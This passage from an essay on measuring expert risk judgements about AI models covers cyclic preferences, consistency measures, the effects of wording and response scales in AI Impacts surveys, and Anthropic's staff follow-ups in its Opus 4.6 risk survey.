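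Software will still fit the Bradley-Terry model to cyclic data. If model A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 67% of the time, the best fit gives all three the same strength and predicts 50% for every pair. A manager who saw only the strengths would think her staff couldn't tell the models apart, although they had a clear preference in every pair.

### Sensible rules that lead in a circle

Suppose an engineer ranks three models separately for three kinds of risk.

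| Kind of risk | Riskiest | Middle | Least risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | A | B | C |
| Cyber | B | C | A |
| Autonomy | C | A | B |

When she compares two models, she picks the one that is riskier on more of the three criteria. She picks A over B because it is riskier for biology and autonomy, B over C because it is riskier for biology and cyber, and C over A because it is riskier for cyber and autonomy. Her answers form a cycle even though she applied the same rule every time and made no mistakes. Makhijani and Ugander turn this rule into a statistical model, in which the item that wins on most attributes wins the comparison. With three attributes, the model can represent cycles of any length.

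She would have avoided the cycle by giving each model a total score and comparing the totals. Tversky (1969), in *Intransitivity of Preferences*, suggests that how a questionnaire displays information affects which method people use. They are more likely to form an overall opinion of each option if they see everything about it before moving on to the next, and more likely to weigh up the differences if they see the options compared one attribute at a time. Tversky proved that, with three or more attributes, weighing up differences is guaranteed to avoid cycles only if the weight of each difference is proportional to its size. An engineer who ignores small differences, or who counts every win equally, doesn't meet that condition.

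Ignoring small differences is often reasonable, because test scores are imprecise. Tversky gives the example of an employer who cares most about intelligence but knows that IQ scores are unreliable. He chooses the brighter of two applicants if their scores differ by more than three points, and otherwise the more experienced one. An engineer could treat a hacking benchmark in the same way:

| Model | Benchmark score | Incidents in testing |
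|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 9 |
| B | 62 | 6 |
| C | 64 | 3 |

A and B are only two points apart, so she judges by incidents and calls A riskier than B. For the same reason, she calls B riskier than C. But A and C are four points apart, so she judges by the benchmark and calls C riskier than A. The EU Code's allowance for a negligible margin of error in benchmark scores could produce similar cycles if staff use other evidence whenever two scores are close.

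Sometimes the question itself has cyclic answers. Birnbaum (2021), in *Testing Transitivity of Preference in Individuals*, used gambles that the economists David Butler and Ganna Pogrebna had designed to have this property. The same numbers could describe the damage that three AI models might cause in a year, in millions of dollars, with three equally likely outcomes for each model:

| Model | Possible damage | Average |
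|---|---|---|
| A | 15, 15 or 3 | 11 |
| B | 10, 10 or 10 | 10 |
| C | 27, 5 or 5 | 12.3 |

If the outcomes are independent, A has a two-thirds chance of causing more damage than B, B has a two-thirds chance of causing more than C, and C has a five-ninths chance of causing more than A. An engineer who knew these figures and was asked of each pair, "Which model will probably do more damage?" would give cyclic answers, and they would be correct. If the company asked which model would do more damage on average, the correct order would be C, A, B. A company that cares about rare disasters should ask about average damage anyway, because asking which model will probably do more damage gives no extra weight to C's worst outcome.

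### Cycles in a group

The table of three kinds of risk could also describe three engineers, each with a consistent ranking. The first ranks the models A, B, C; the second ranks them B, C, A; and the third ranks them C, A, B. If they vote on each pair, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this paradox in 1785.

A larger group can also produce a cycle even though no member's own ranking contains one. Suppose that six of sixteen engineers rank the models A, B, C, five rank them B, C, A, and five rank them C, A, B. A majority then prefers A to B by 11 votes to 5, B to C by 11 to 5, and C to A by 10 to 6. A company should therefore look for cycles in each person's answers before combining them, because a cycle in the totals may only mean that staff disagree.

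One person can produce the same pattern over time. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober's *Transitivity of Preferences* gives the example of a student who repeatedly offers his adviser a choice between two meeting places. Over 30 offers of each pair, she chooses the alumni centre over the library 20 times, the library over the coffee shop 20 times, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre 20 times. She teaches in a different building on each of three days and always picks the place closer to where she is teaching, so her preferences are transitive at any given moment, although the totals make her seem irrational.

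An engineer might think mostly about biology in the week when a colleague circulates a report on pathogens, and mostly about cyberattacks in the week after a security incident. If she answered some questions in each week, her combined answers could form a cycle even though her views were consistent within each week.

### Counting circular triads

In 1940, the statisticians Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a way to count the cycles in one person's answers. It requires a forced choice for every pair of n items. If a₁ is the number of times the person chose the first item, a₂ the number for the second, and so on, the number of circular triads is:

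d = n(n − 1)(2n − 1)/12 − ½(a₁² + a₂² + … + aₙ²)

Imagine that an engineer compares five models. She calls A riskier than B, C and D, B riskier than C, D and E, C riskier than D and E, and D riskier than E. But she also calls E riskier than A. The models have 3, 3, 2, 1 and 1 wins, so:

d = 5 × 4 × 9/12 − ½(9 + 9 + 4 + 1 + 1) = 15 − 12 = 3

The formula works because, in any group of three without a cycle, exactly one model beats both of the others. A model with three wins does this in three groups, a model with two wins does it in one, and a model with one win never does. The two models with three wins and the one with two therefore account for 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 of the ten possible groups, so the other three must be circular.

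Kendall and Babington Smith also defined a coefficient of consistency, which is 1 when there are no cycles and 0 when there are as many as possible:

coefficient = 1 − d / (largest possible d)

The largest possible d is (n³ − n)/24 when n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 when n is even. With five models this maximum is 5, so the engineer's coefficient is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4.

That is worse than the average for someone who flips a coin for every answer. Three coin flips have eight equally likely results, two of which are cycles, so each group of three has a 25% chance of being circular. Ten groups therefore contain 2.5 circular triads on average, which gives a coefficient of 0.5. Yet nine of the engineer's ten answers fit the ranking A, B, C, D, E. All three cycles come from the other answer, that E is riskier than A, which could have been a misclick.

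The number of cycles depends heavily on which answer is out of place. If she had reversed A and C instead, there would have been only one cycle. Reversing A and B would have caused none, because that would just produce a different ranking. Regenwetter and colleagues give an extreme example with 102 items, in which reversing one pair creates one cycle and reversing another creates 100. Slater (1961), in *Inconsistencies in a schedule of paired comparisons*, objected that Kendall and Babington Smith had justified counting triads only by its simplicity and convenience. He preferred to count the fewest answers that would have to change to produce a ranking. For this engineer that number is one, which describes her answers much better than a coefficient of 0.4.

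Short questionnaires provide little evidence of consistency, because somebody who answers at random may avoid cycles by luck.

| Models | Questions | Average circular triads from coin flips | Largest possible number | Chance that coin flips produce no cycle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.25 | 1 | 75% |
| 4 | 6 | 1 | 2 | 38% |
| 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 5 | 12% |
| 6 | 15 | 5 | 8 | 2% |
| 7 | 21 | 8.75 | 14 | 0.2% |

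If sixteen engineers each compared three models in pairs by flipping coins, about twelve of them would give answers with no cycles. One person has to compare at least six models before a lack of cycles is good evidence, at the usual 5% level, that they aren't answering at random.

Respondents who compare many models can easily be more consistent than chance. The aircraft wiring experts compared 15 environments, which form 455 groups of three, or triads. Random choices would make about 114 of these triads circular on average. By the usual approximate test, an expert with 95 circular triads would still be significantly more consistent than chance. The test can therefore identify respondents who are guessing or not paying attention, but a respondent who passes may still be an unreliable judge.

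The order of the options within each pair also affects the coefficient. Suppose an engineer always picks the first option without reading it. If each of five models, A to E, comes first in two of its four pairs, every model gets two wins, there are five circular triads and the coefficient is 0. But if the questionnaire lists every pair in alphabetical order, the same behaviour produces the ranking A, B, C, D, E and a perfect coefficient of 1. Counterbalancing the order within each questionnaire therefore makes careless answers easier to find.

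### Saaty's consistency ratio

Some questionnaires ask how many times riskier one item is than another, as the ferry survey did. Such answers can be inconsistent even when they don't form a cycle. If an engineer says A is twice as risky as B and B twice as risky as C, she should also say A is four times as risky as C.

The American mathematician Thomas Saaty developed a measure of this kind of inconsistency for the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), a method for making decisions by paired comparison. The analyst puts the ratios in a square table with one row and one column for each item, and calculates a number called its largest eigenvalue, λ. With n items, λ equals n if all the ratios agree, and is larger if they don't. Saaty's consistency ratio compares the excess with what random answers would give:

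consistency index = (λ − n)/(n − 1)

consistency ratio = consistency index / average consistency index of random answers

Saaty's rule of thumb is that a ratio of up to 0.1 is acceptable, and that people should otherwise reconsider their answers. For three items, his average for random answers was 0.58, and λ is easy to calculate:

λ = 1 + x + 1/x, where x³ = (A to B) × (B to C) / (A to C)

The following examples show what the ratio can miss:

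| Risk of A relative to B | Risk of B relative to C | Risk of A relative to C | Consistency ratio | Order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | A, B, C |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 | C, B, A |
| 3 | 3 | 2 | 0.22 | A, B, C |
| 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.83 | 0.03 | Cycle |

The first two engineers ranked the models in opposite orders, so at least one of them must be wrong, but both have perfect ratios. The main objection to using the ratio as a measure of quality is that it measures consistency rather than accuracy, so a person who is consistently mistaken will pass. The 0.1 limit may also do harm if people adjust their answers to meet it, since they can make their numbers agree without learning more about the models.

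The third engineer fails because her ratios don't multiply correctly, although her order is clear. The fourth gives cyclic answers but passes easily because the differences she reported were small. Iida proposes checking for cycles separately by reducing the ratios to plain choices and applying Kendall and Babington Smith's test. That check would be more useful than Saaty's ratio to a company that only needs to know the order of its models.

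### Are people really intransitive?

Psychologists disagree about whether the cycles in people's answers ever reflect cyclic preferences or come only from mistakes and changes of mind. Nearly all the evidence is about gambles and other matters of taste, which have no correct answer, so it applies only indirectly to judgements of risk.

Tversky set out to produce cycles. He made five gambles in which the chance of winning rose from 7/24 to 11/24 while the prize fell from $5.00 to $4.00. Participants saw the chances as coloured sectors of a disc, which made small differences hard to notice. He expected some people to compare neighbouring gambles by their prizes and distant ones by their chances of winning. After screening 18 Harvard students, he selected the eight who seemed most likely to do this, and each chose between the gambles in every pair 20 times over five weeks.

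One student chose the bigger prize 75% to 85% of the time when comparing neighbouring gambles, but chose the gamble with the biggest prize over the one with the smallest only 15% of the time. Tversky concluded that five of the eight students violated weak stochastic transitivity. In a second experiment, other students compared college applicants by intellectual ability, emotional stability and social skills, and 31% of the triads were circular. None of these students realised afterwards that they had been inconsistent, and a few emphatically denied that they could have been.

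Regenwetter and colleagues challenged this conclusion in 2011. They pointed out that an earlier reanalysis, with a more suitable statistical test, had found a significant violation by only one of Tversky's eight students. They also objected to weak stochastic transitivity as a standard, because someone whose preferences change can violate it while being transitive at every moment, like the adviser in their example. They preferred a different condition:

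P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The adviser meets this condition, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C 70% of the time would not, because the total is 1.1. If B ranks above A at most 10% of the time and C ranks above B at most 10% of the time, C can rank above A at most 20% of the time, but this person would choose C over A 30% of the time.

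By this standard too, only one of Tversky's eight students showed a significant violation. Regenwetter and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 18 unscreened students and added two sets of gambles. Only one student significantly violated the condition, in two of the three sets. They concluded that there was little evidence of intransitive preferences, and that changing preferences and chance could explain nearly all the apparent cycles. Their results also cast doubt on counting cycles, because many students had more circular triads than the one significant violator, but their answers still fitted a mixture of transitive rankings.

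Birnbaum (2011) disputed the assumption that people make each choice by drawing at random from a mixture of preferences in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, a published comment on this work. His later paper explains why the percentages for each pair can't settle the question. Suppose a person chooses A over B, B over C and C over A one third of the time, follows the opposite cycle one third of the time, and ranks them A, B, C the rest of the time. Overall, she chooses A over B two thirds of the time, and does the same for B over C and A over C. These figures satisfy both weak stochastic transitivity and the condition that Regenwetter and colleagues prefer, although two thirds of her judgements are cyclic.

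The opposite mistake is also possible. The person with 90%, 90% and 70% might always believe that A is above B and B above C, but answer by mistake 10% of the time on the first two questions and 30% of the time on the third. Regenwetter and colleagues would take those figures as evidence of intransitivity, whereas Birnbaum can explain them with one fixed order and some mistaken answers.

Birnbaum separates slips from changes of mind by asking each question twice in the same session. He assumes that a person's real opinion stays the same within a session, so any reversal must be an error. If the chance of an error is e, the two answers will differ when exactly one of them is wrong:

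chance of a reversal = 2e(1 − e)

An error rate of 10% therefore leads to reversals 18% of the time. Using this method with Butler and Pogrebna's gambles, Birnbaum asked 22 people every question 60 times, twice in each of 30 sessions. Most people's answers were consistent with transitivity, but seven showed significant evidence of cyclic preferences at least part of the time, and 14 seemed to have changed their preferences during the study.

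The two sides have not settled their disagreement. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013) argued in *Reply* that the tests Birnbaum had used to challenge the assumption of independent choices had unknown error rates, and that his results did not replicate within the same participant. Both sides found that most people were transitive most of the time, but they disagree about a minority of people. Part of the difference in their results may come from Birnbaum using different gambles from Tversky's. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) gave Tversky's gambles and others to Meta's Llama language models and found that violations of transitivity were rare there too.

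Both sides needed at least 20 answers per pair from each person, which no company is likely to get from its engineers. A company that finds a cycle in an engineer's answers to a staff survey won't be able to prove that her underlying view is cyclic, but it may only need to know whether it can rely on those answers and what caused the contradiction.

### What an organiser can do with a cycle

A few cycles are normal even among careful people. Suppose every engineer believes A is riskier than B and B is riskier than C, but answers 10% of questions wrongly. Each engineer then has a 9% chance of producing a cycle, and the chance that at least one of sixteen engineers produces one is about 78%.

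The easiest response to a cycle is to ask about all three pairs again, because the cycle doesn't show which answer was a mistake. With the same 10% error rate, an engineer who produced a cycle by accident would give the same cyclic answers again only about 7% of the time, so a cycle that returns probably has some other cause. One possibility is that she remembers her earlier answers and repeats them. Tversky mixed in irrelevant gambles to prevent this, and a company could mix in comparisons of other models.

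If the cycle returns, the organiser can ask which kind of risk the engineer had in mind for each pair, and then ask separate questions about biology, cyber and autonomy. In the earlier example, this would replace the cycle with three clear rankings. The company's managers would still have to decide how much each kind of risk matters, but they could do so openly instead of leaving it to each engineer's own rule. Separate questions also fit the EU Code's approach of comparing models one risk at a time.

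Allowing ties removes cycles that come from forced guesses. If all sixteen engineers saw no difference between three models and had to choose anyway, about four of them would produce a cycle. Regenwetter and colleagues recommend letting people say they are indifferent. But even with ties allowed, an engineer may see no difference between A and B or between B and C, yet think C clearly riskier than A, because two differences too small to notice can add up to a noticeable one. Kendall and Babington Smith's formula also assumes no ties, so the organiser would need another way to measure consistency.

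When none of this resolves the cycle, the company can report a partial order, which ranks only the models that the answers separate. If an engineer calls D riskier than each of A, B and C, but her judgements of those three form a cycle, the company can report that D is the riskiest and that she gave no clear order for the rest. It should repeat the questions first, because one slip can make a partial order almost useless. In the five-model example, the answer that E is riskier than A connects all five models in one cycle, so the company cannot rank any of them above the others.

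Hiding the cycle by asking fewer questions would be a mistake. To save time, an organiser might ask the engineer to compare two models and then compare the riskier one with the third. With a cycle, as Tversky notes for job applicants, the result depends on which pair comes first. If the engineer starts with A and B, she picks A as riskier, then picks C over A, so C ranks as the riskiest. If she starts with B and C, the result is A, and if she starts with A and C, it is B. The organiser's choice of first pair would therefore determine which model ranked as the riskiest, and the answers would show no contradiction.

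The same problem can affect the choice of a reference model. Suppose a company could compare its new model, A, with either of two approved models, B and C. The engineer thinks A is riskier than B but less risky than C, so A fails the first comparison and passes the second. If the company asked only about C, it would get a favourable answer without learning that her judgements conflict. Comparing A with B, and B with C, would take two more questions.

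## How wording, units and answer options change the answer

The best evidence on how much a question's wording might affect developers' risk judgements comes from AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace that has surveyed AI researchers since 2016 and deliberately varies its questions. The respondents predict the future of AI in general rather than judge models they built, and no release decision depends on their answers.

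*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes the autumn 2023 survey. The 2,778 respondents, 15% of those contacted, had all published at one of six leading AI conferences and journals. On many topics, the organisers gave different versions of a question to random subsets of respondents. With groups this large, a wide gap between the answers to two versions almost certainly comes from the questions rather than from who received them.

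### Years and probabilities

Grace and colleagues asked every question about when AI would reach a milestone in two forms. Half of the respondents estimated the chance that AI would reach the milestone within fixed periods, such as 10, 20 and 50 years. The other half estimated how many years it would take for the chance to reach fixed levels of 10%, 50% and 90%. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averaged the curves.

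One milestone was "high-level machine intelligence", the point at which unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The average curve reached 50% after 17 years when the probabilities were fixed, and after 34 years when the years were fixed. For any date in between, such as 20 years ahead, the first group's average is therefore above 50% and the second group's is below it.

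The published forecast, a 50% chance by 2047, gives equal weight to both forms of the question. It was 13 years earlier than the 2022 survey's forecast. That difference is smaller than the one between the two forms, even though AI progressed rapidly in the year between the surveys. The trend is still informative because each survey used both forms. Earlier surveys also produced later dates when the question fixed the years, but Grace and colleagues do not know which form is more accurate.

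Anthropic's question about Opus 4.6 resembled the fixed-years form, since it set a period of three months and asked for a probability. Nobody has tested this on developers, but if they react as these researchers did, asking how many months it would take to reach a 50% chance would have produced more worrying answers.

### Tasks and occupations

Another random group of respondents estimated when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. The forecasts for tasks and occupations are decades apart, even though occupations consist of tasks and a machine that can do every task should therefore be able to do every occupation.

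| Survey | 50% chance that machines can do every task | 50% chance that machines can do every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

In 2023, 1,714 people answered questions about tasks and 774 about occupations. The figures for 2024 come from *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, which AI Impacts published only in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses in December 2024 and received 2,052 replies. It kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

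Portfolio also reports that the survey probably underrepresents researchers at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the conferences that AI Impacts samples from. The survey is therefore especially unlikely to reach the people whose judgement matters most for a release decision.

The noun may not be the only cause of the gap. Grace and colleagues point out that only the questions about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. People in the occupations group also first estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers could be automated, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made their general forecast later. Some may have pictured physical work, or answered when employers would adopt the machines rather than when automation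 would be feasible. The survey shows that two similar-looking sets of questions can give very different answers, but it does not isolate the effect of one word.

Capability thresholds have the same ambiguity. "Could this model replace a junior researcher?" is about an occupation, so it brings to mind everything a colleague does, including the parts nobody writes down. Asking separately about each task in a junior researcher's week might make the same model look much closer to the threshold.

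### Extinction

Respondents to the 2023 survey also received one of three questions about the worst outcomes, again at random.

| Question | What should the respondent give a probability for? | Respondents | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 16.2% | 5% |
| Loss of control | Human inability to control future advanced AI systems causing the same outcome | 661 | 19.4% | 10% |
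| 100 years | Future AI advances causing the same outcome within the next 100 years | 655 | 14.4% | 5% |

Losing control of AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so people should rate extinction from loss of control as no more likely than extinction from AI advances in general. But their mean answer for loss of control was 3.2 points higher, a difference that chance would produce less than 1% of the time. The mean was also higher for loss of control in 2022, when there were far fewer respondents. Naming a cause may make extinction easier to imagine, and so seem more likely. Or some respondents may have read the question as "If humans cannot control AI, how likely is extinction?", in which case a higher answer would be reasonable.

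The 100-year limit lowered the mean by only 1.8 points compared with the general question, a difference that could be due to chance. People may expect nearly all of the risk to fall within a century, or they may pay little attention to the time limit. The second possibility would be a problem for a company that asks staff about the next three months, because their answers might not reflect that period.

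Grace and colleagues call the three sets of answers mostly consistent, and they are, compared with the forecasts about dates. The difference is larger for another question, in which almost every respondent was told to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist and to divide 100% among possible outcomes for humanity. The mean for "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" was 9%, whereas the three direct questions had a combined mean of about 17%. If anything, one would expect the 9% to be higher, because respondents had to assume that very powerful AI would exist and because "extremely bad" covers more than extinction. One likely reason it was lower is that respondents had to divide the same 100% among good and neutral outcomes too. The median was still 5%, so the difference must have come mostly from people who gave high answers to the direct questions.

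In the 2024 survey, the median answer to the general question doubled to 10%, while the mean rose only from 16.2% to 18.3%. The doubling reflects a smaller change in opinion than it suggests, because people tend to answer in round numbers, and the median can jump from one round number to the next when a few of them change their minds. Between 41% and 51% of respondents to the 2023 questions gave at least 10%, depending on the wording. In 2024, 51% did across all three wordings combined, just enough to put the median at 10%. In a group of sixteen engineers where nine said 5% and seven said 10%, the median would double if two of the nine switched to 10%, so a company should publish every answer rather than only the median.

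### Percentages and odds

The largest wording effect in this area comes from members of the public. Ezra Karger and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute used different question formats to ask college graduates for estimates of existential risk from AI. In one version, described in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its survey methods, respondents saw examples of rare events unrelated to AI, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X". Their estimates were nearly six orders of magnitude lower than those from the other format. A fall of a full six orders would turn 5% into 1 in 20 million.

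The version with odds changed the answer format and also included an example about lightning, so the comparison cannot show which change mattered. Asking for a percentage makes many people think in whole numbers, and the smallest of these above zero is 1%. With "1 in X", respondents can write a million as easily as a hundred. But the lightning example also gave them an idea of how small a risk can be, and might have lowered their answers even if they had been typing percentages.

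Lay results may not carry over to developers, who use very small probabilities more often. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect could apply to AI researchers to some extent, though they think that expertise and quantitative training might reduce it. AI Impacts gives several reasons for doubting that a researcher's 5% really means something tiny:

- Somebody who believes 0.0001% but feels obliged to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%, not 5%.
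- Many researchers gave answers well above 5%, and it is hard to believe that they all meant minuscule numbers too.
- Researchers who had thought a lot about the effects of very advanced AI gave similar or somewhat higher answers than the rest. If more thought led people to the lower numbers, the opposite should have happened.

The first two reasons are persuasive if people have a number in mind and report it badly, but weaker if they have no settled number and build one from whatever the questionnaire provides. The third reason holds up better in that case, but people who already worry about AI are also more likely to spend time thinking about it. AI Impacts adds that it knows of only one study that has observed such an extreme effect, and that nobody knows whether the lower answers are more accurate. If an engineer gives 5% in one format and 1 in 20 million in another, the company therefore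 doesn't yet know which answer to believe.

### Anchors, scales, parts and labels

Psychologists have several explanations for such shifts, mostly from experiments on subjects far from AI.

Anchoring is the tendency of people's estimates to shift toward a number they have just seen. In *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974), Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe spinning a wheel of fortune in front of participants, who then estimated the percentage of African countries in the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% when the wheel stopped at 10 and 45% when it stopped at 65. The participants knew that the number was irrelevant. A number in a survey usually looks relevant, which may make it harder to ignore. The 50-year period in the AI Impacts questions could have anchored people who had been thinking in terms of one decade.

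Answer options also suggest to respondents what is normal. Norbert Schwarz and colleagues tested this in *Response Scales* (1985) by asking people how much television they watched each day. On a scale running from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours", 16% chose the top option. In another group, whose lowest option was "up to two and a half hours", 38% reported watching more than that. People seem to assume that the middle of the scale describes an average person and place themselves in relation to it.

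An engineer could read a risk scale the same way. If the lowest option is "less than 50%", she may infer that the company would not be surprised by answers near 50%, or that it doesn't care about differences below that. If the options go down to one in ten million, she may infer that any competent colleague thinks the risk is tiny.

Unpacking an event means dividing it into parts. The probabilities people give the parts often add up to more than the probability they give the whole event. In *Support Theory* (1994), Tversky and Derek Koehler report that people gave an average probability of 58% that a randomly chosen death was due to natural causes. Other people judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately, and their average estimates added up to 73%. Naming the parts reminds people of possibilities they had overlooked, and people give each part some probability of its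 own.

In the Delphi study in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts judged 18 of 24 AI risks to have more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 if business continued as usual. A catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be over 85%. If they all described the same few events, it could be little more than 10%. The total must be somewhere in between, because categories such as dangerous capabilities and weapons clearly overlap. A company that asks separately about biology, cyber and autonomy should therefore also ask for the total rather than calculate it by adding up the parts.

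Two people can describe a risk in the same words and mean different probabilities. Sherman Kent, who led the office that wrote intelligence estimates for the CIA, gave an example in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964). In 1951 his board agreed that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia was a "serious possibility", but when he asked his colleagues what odds they had in mind, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

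The AI Impacts survey reduces this problem by tying some of its labels to ranges, with "unlikely" meaning 10–40% and "even chance" meaning 40–60%. These ranges suit ordinary forecasts but are too wide for catastrophes, since "very unlikely" has to cover everything below 10%. Anthropic's public labels, such as "very low", have no ranges attached.

A label can also combine probability and severity. In the 2023 survey, 86% of respondents thought the spread of false information deserved "substantial" or "extreme" concern. Grace and colleagues note that people might have chosen those words because they expected the problem to be disastrous, or because they thought it was almost certain to happen, and the data can't separate the two. The Delphi study avoided this by asking about probability and severity separately, as well as about overall concern.

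Some changes of wording have no detectable effect. AI Impacts asked whether society should give AI safety research more priority, using two definitions of that research, one with an extra example about reducing bias. Among 1,329 respondents, the difference in answers was close to zero. Organisers cannot easily tell in advance which changes will matter, so they have to test them.

### Predictions and worries

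Some researchers object to asking for the probability of a catastrophe at all. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue that the AI Impacts survey treats researchers as if they had privileged knowledge of the future. In their view, this hides disagreement and uncertainty, and leaves no room for other ways of thinking about risk.

Their own survey, from the summer of 2024, included an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3% of researchers named existential risk, and another 4% mentioned alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (11%), other misuse (10%), misinformation (9%) and jobs (7%). They analysed answers from 4,260 people, all of whom had posted AI-related papers online. About 5% of those invited completed the survey.

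This result is compatible with the AI Impacts figures, because someone can believe both that AI has a 10% chance of causing human extinction and that misinformation is the more pressing problem. Portfolio makes the same point. The AI Impacts surveys also produce a similar order when they include a list of concerns. In 2024, 83% of respondents thought that false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly chosen goals.

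An open question shows what comes to mind first, but not how likely people think it is, and people may leave out a serious risk because something else seems more immediate. A direct question about extinction gets an estimate from everyone, including people who would never have brought it up. For a staff survey, O'Donovan and colleagues' criticism is a good reason to begin with an open question about what worries people. If the company asks only about its chosen threshold, it won't learn about dangers that the threshold doesn't cover.

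Other critics object to the questions' assumptions. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the 2023 survey and declined to take it. He told *Scientific American* ("AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks") that many questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required people to assume that machines would one day outperform humans at everything. He also doubted that most respondents had analysed the risk carefully, and noted that nobody asked them to support their numbers. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher in Amsterdam, took part and regretted it, partly because the survey did not specify how extinction would happen.

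Van Erven's complaint is reasonable, but more detailed questions would not necessarily produce lower estimates. Of the three questions, the one about loss of control came closest to describing a mechanism, and it had the highest mean. Detail can help people reason about a risk, but it can also make the risk more vivid.

Grace replied in Scientific American that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should include the question. Much of AI Impacts' defence concerns who took part. Its invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Researchers who had thought little about the effects of machines smarter than people gave the same median as the whole sample, 5%, so participation by activists does not explain the result. This is good evidence against biased recruitment, but it doesn't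 answer the objection about framing, because if a question can influence the number people give, it is most likely to influence those who have barely considered the subject.

### How AI Impacts tested its questions

Before its survey, AI Impacts had test respondents explain aloud, as they answered, what they thought each question meant and how they were arriving at an answer. It then improved the wording. It also asks about several topics in more than one way. Nearly all its questions stay identical from year to year, so a change in the answers is unlikely to come from a change in wording.

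Talking aloud is a good way to find misunderstandings, but it may miss anchoring, because people rarely notice that a number has influenced them. It also misses some misunderstandings. One question in the 2023 survey asked how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with half as much funding, computing power or research effort. More people answered "0%" or "100%" than the organisers expected, so they suspected that some respondents had misread it.

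A company could run the same kind of test with three or four colleagues in an afternoon. Such a test might have shown Anthropic that staff could misread the question in its Opus 4.6 survey.

### Wording a survey for developers

No experiment has tested any of the following advice on developers. It is a set of inferences from researchers, students and the public.

The survey's title and the labels inside the questionnaire should not name the threshold or suggest an expected result. A title such as "Survey on the capabilities of model C" would be enough. The company can still tell staff how it will use their answers, as METR accepted in its review of the Anthropic survey, but it can do so in a sentence that gives equal weight to both outcomes.

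Staff should be able to type any probability instead of choosing from a list of ranges. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, gives the quartiles for extinction or extreme disempowerment in the 2024 survey of AI researchers as 1%, 10% and 25%. If the lowest option had been "less than 50%", at least three quarters of those researchers would have ticked it, and their wide disagreement would have looked like consensus. A box for numbers avoids this and gives no hint about what other people are likely to answer.

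The answer box also needs to accept very small numbers. AI Impacts suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in its data represent tiny fractions of a percent. This hardly affects its median, but a company claiming "very low" risk needs to know whether its staff mean 1 in 100 or 1 in 100,000. The instructions could allow both decimals and odds. If a company prefers fixed options, it could space them by factors of ten, such as 0.01–0.1%, 0.1–1% and 1–10%, and check whether listing so many small numbers lowers the answers.

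Such a check requires a split-sample test, in which a randomly chosen half of the staff get one version and the other half get another. With sixteen people, the test can detect only very large effects. It could reveal a shift like the one in the odds experiment, which is the kind most likely to change a decision. Answers to the extinction questions varied so much that a survey would need about 900 people per version for an 80% chance of detecting the 3.2-point gap between the general and loss-of-control questions. To detect smaller effects, the company would have to combine several surveys, as it would for question order.

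Researchers can also ask each person two related questions, such as how likely a model is to cause any serious incident this year and how likely it is to cause one through a cyberattack. If her answer for cyberattacks is higher, she has contradicted herself, and researchers can see this without a comparison group. But people may notice the connection and adjust their answers to make them consistent.

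If two versions of a question give very different answers, averaging them may hide the problem. Suppose eight engineers answer 5% to one version and eight others answer 1 in 20 million to the other. The ordinary average is 2.5%, while the geometric mean is 0.005%, which is 500 times smaller. AI Impacts could reasonably combine forecasts of 17 and 34 years, but here the result would depend on which average the company used. The company should report the two groups separately and treat the risk as unknown within that range until it has better evidence.

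The published result should also keep the units of the question. According to a comment under its *Introducing LEAP the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct a report that presented a predicted share of its panel of AI experts as a probability. The experts had estimated what share of the panel would say in 2030 that AI had followed a "rapid" scenario, and their average was 23%. The report originally gave this as the probability of the scenario, but an expert who is sure that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" may think the scenario very unlikely. If a company asks its engineers how many of their colleagues would call a model dangerous, it should not publish the answer as the chance that the model is dangerous.

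## Follow-up questions, discussion and revised answers

Anthropic sent direct messages to the five people whose first answers in the Opus 4.6 survey implied a higher risk. Following up like this can clear up a misunderstanding, but it can also lead people towards the answer their employer would prefer, and readers could not tell from the final figures which had happened.

### Why the five answers changed

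Anthropic gave two explanations in its system card. Some of the five had been forecasting "an easier or different threshold", and others became more pessimistic about the model after further thought.

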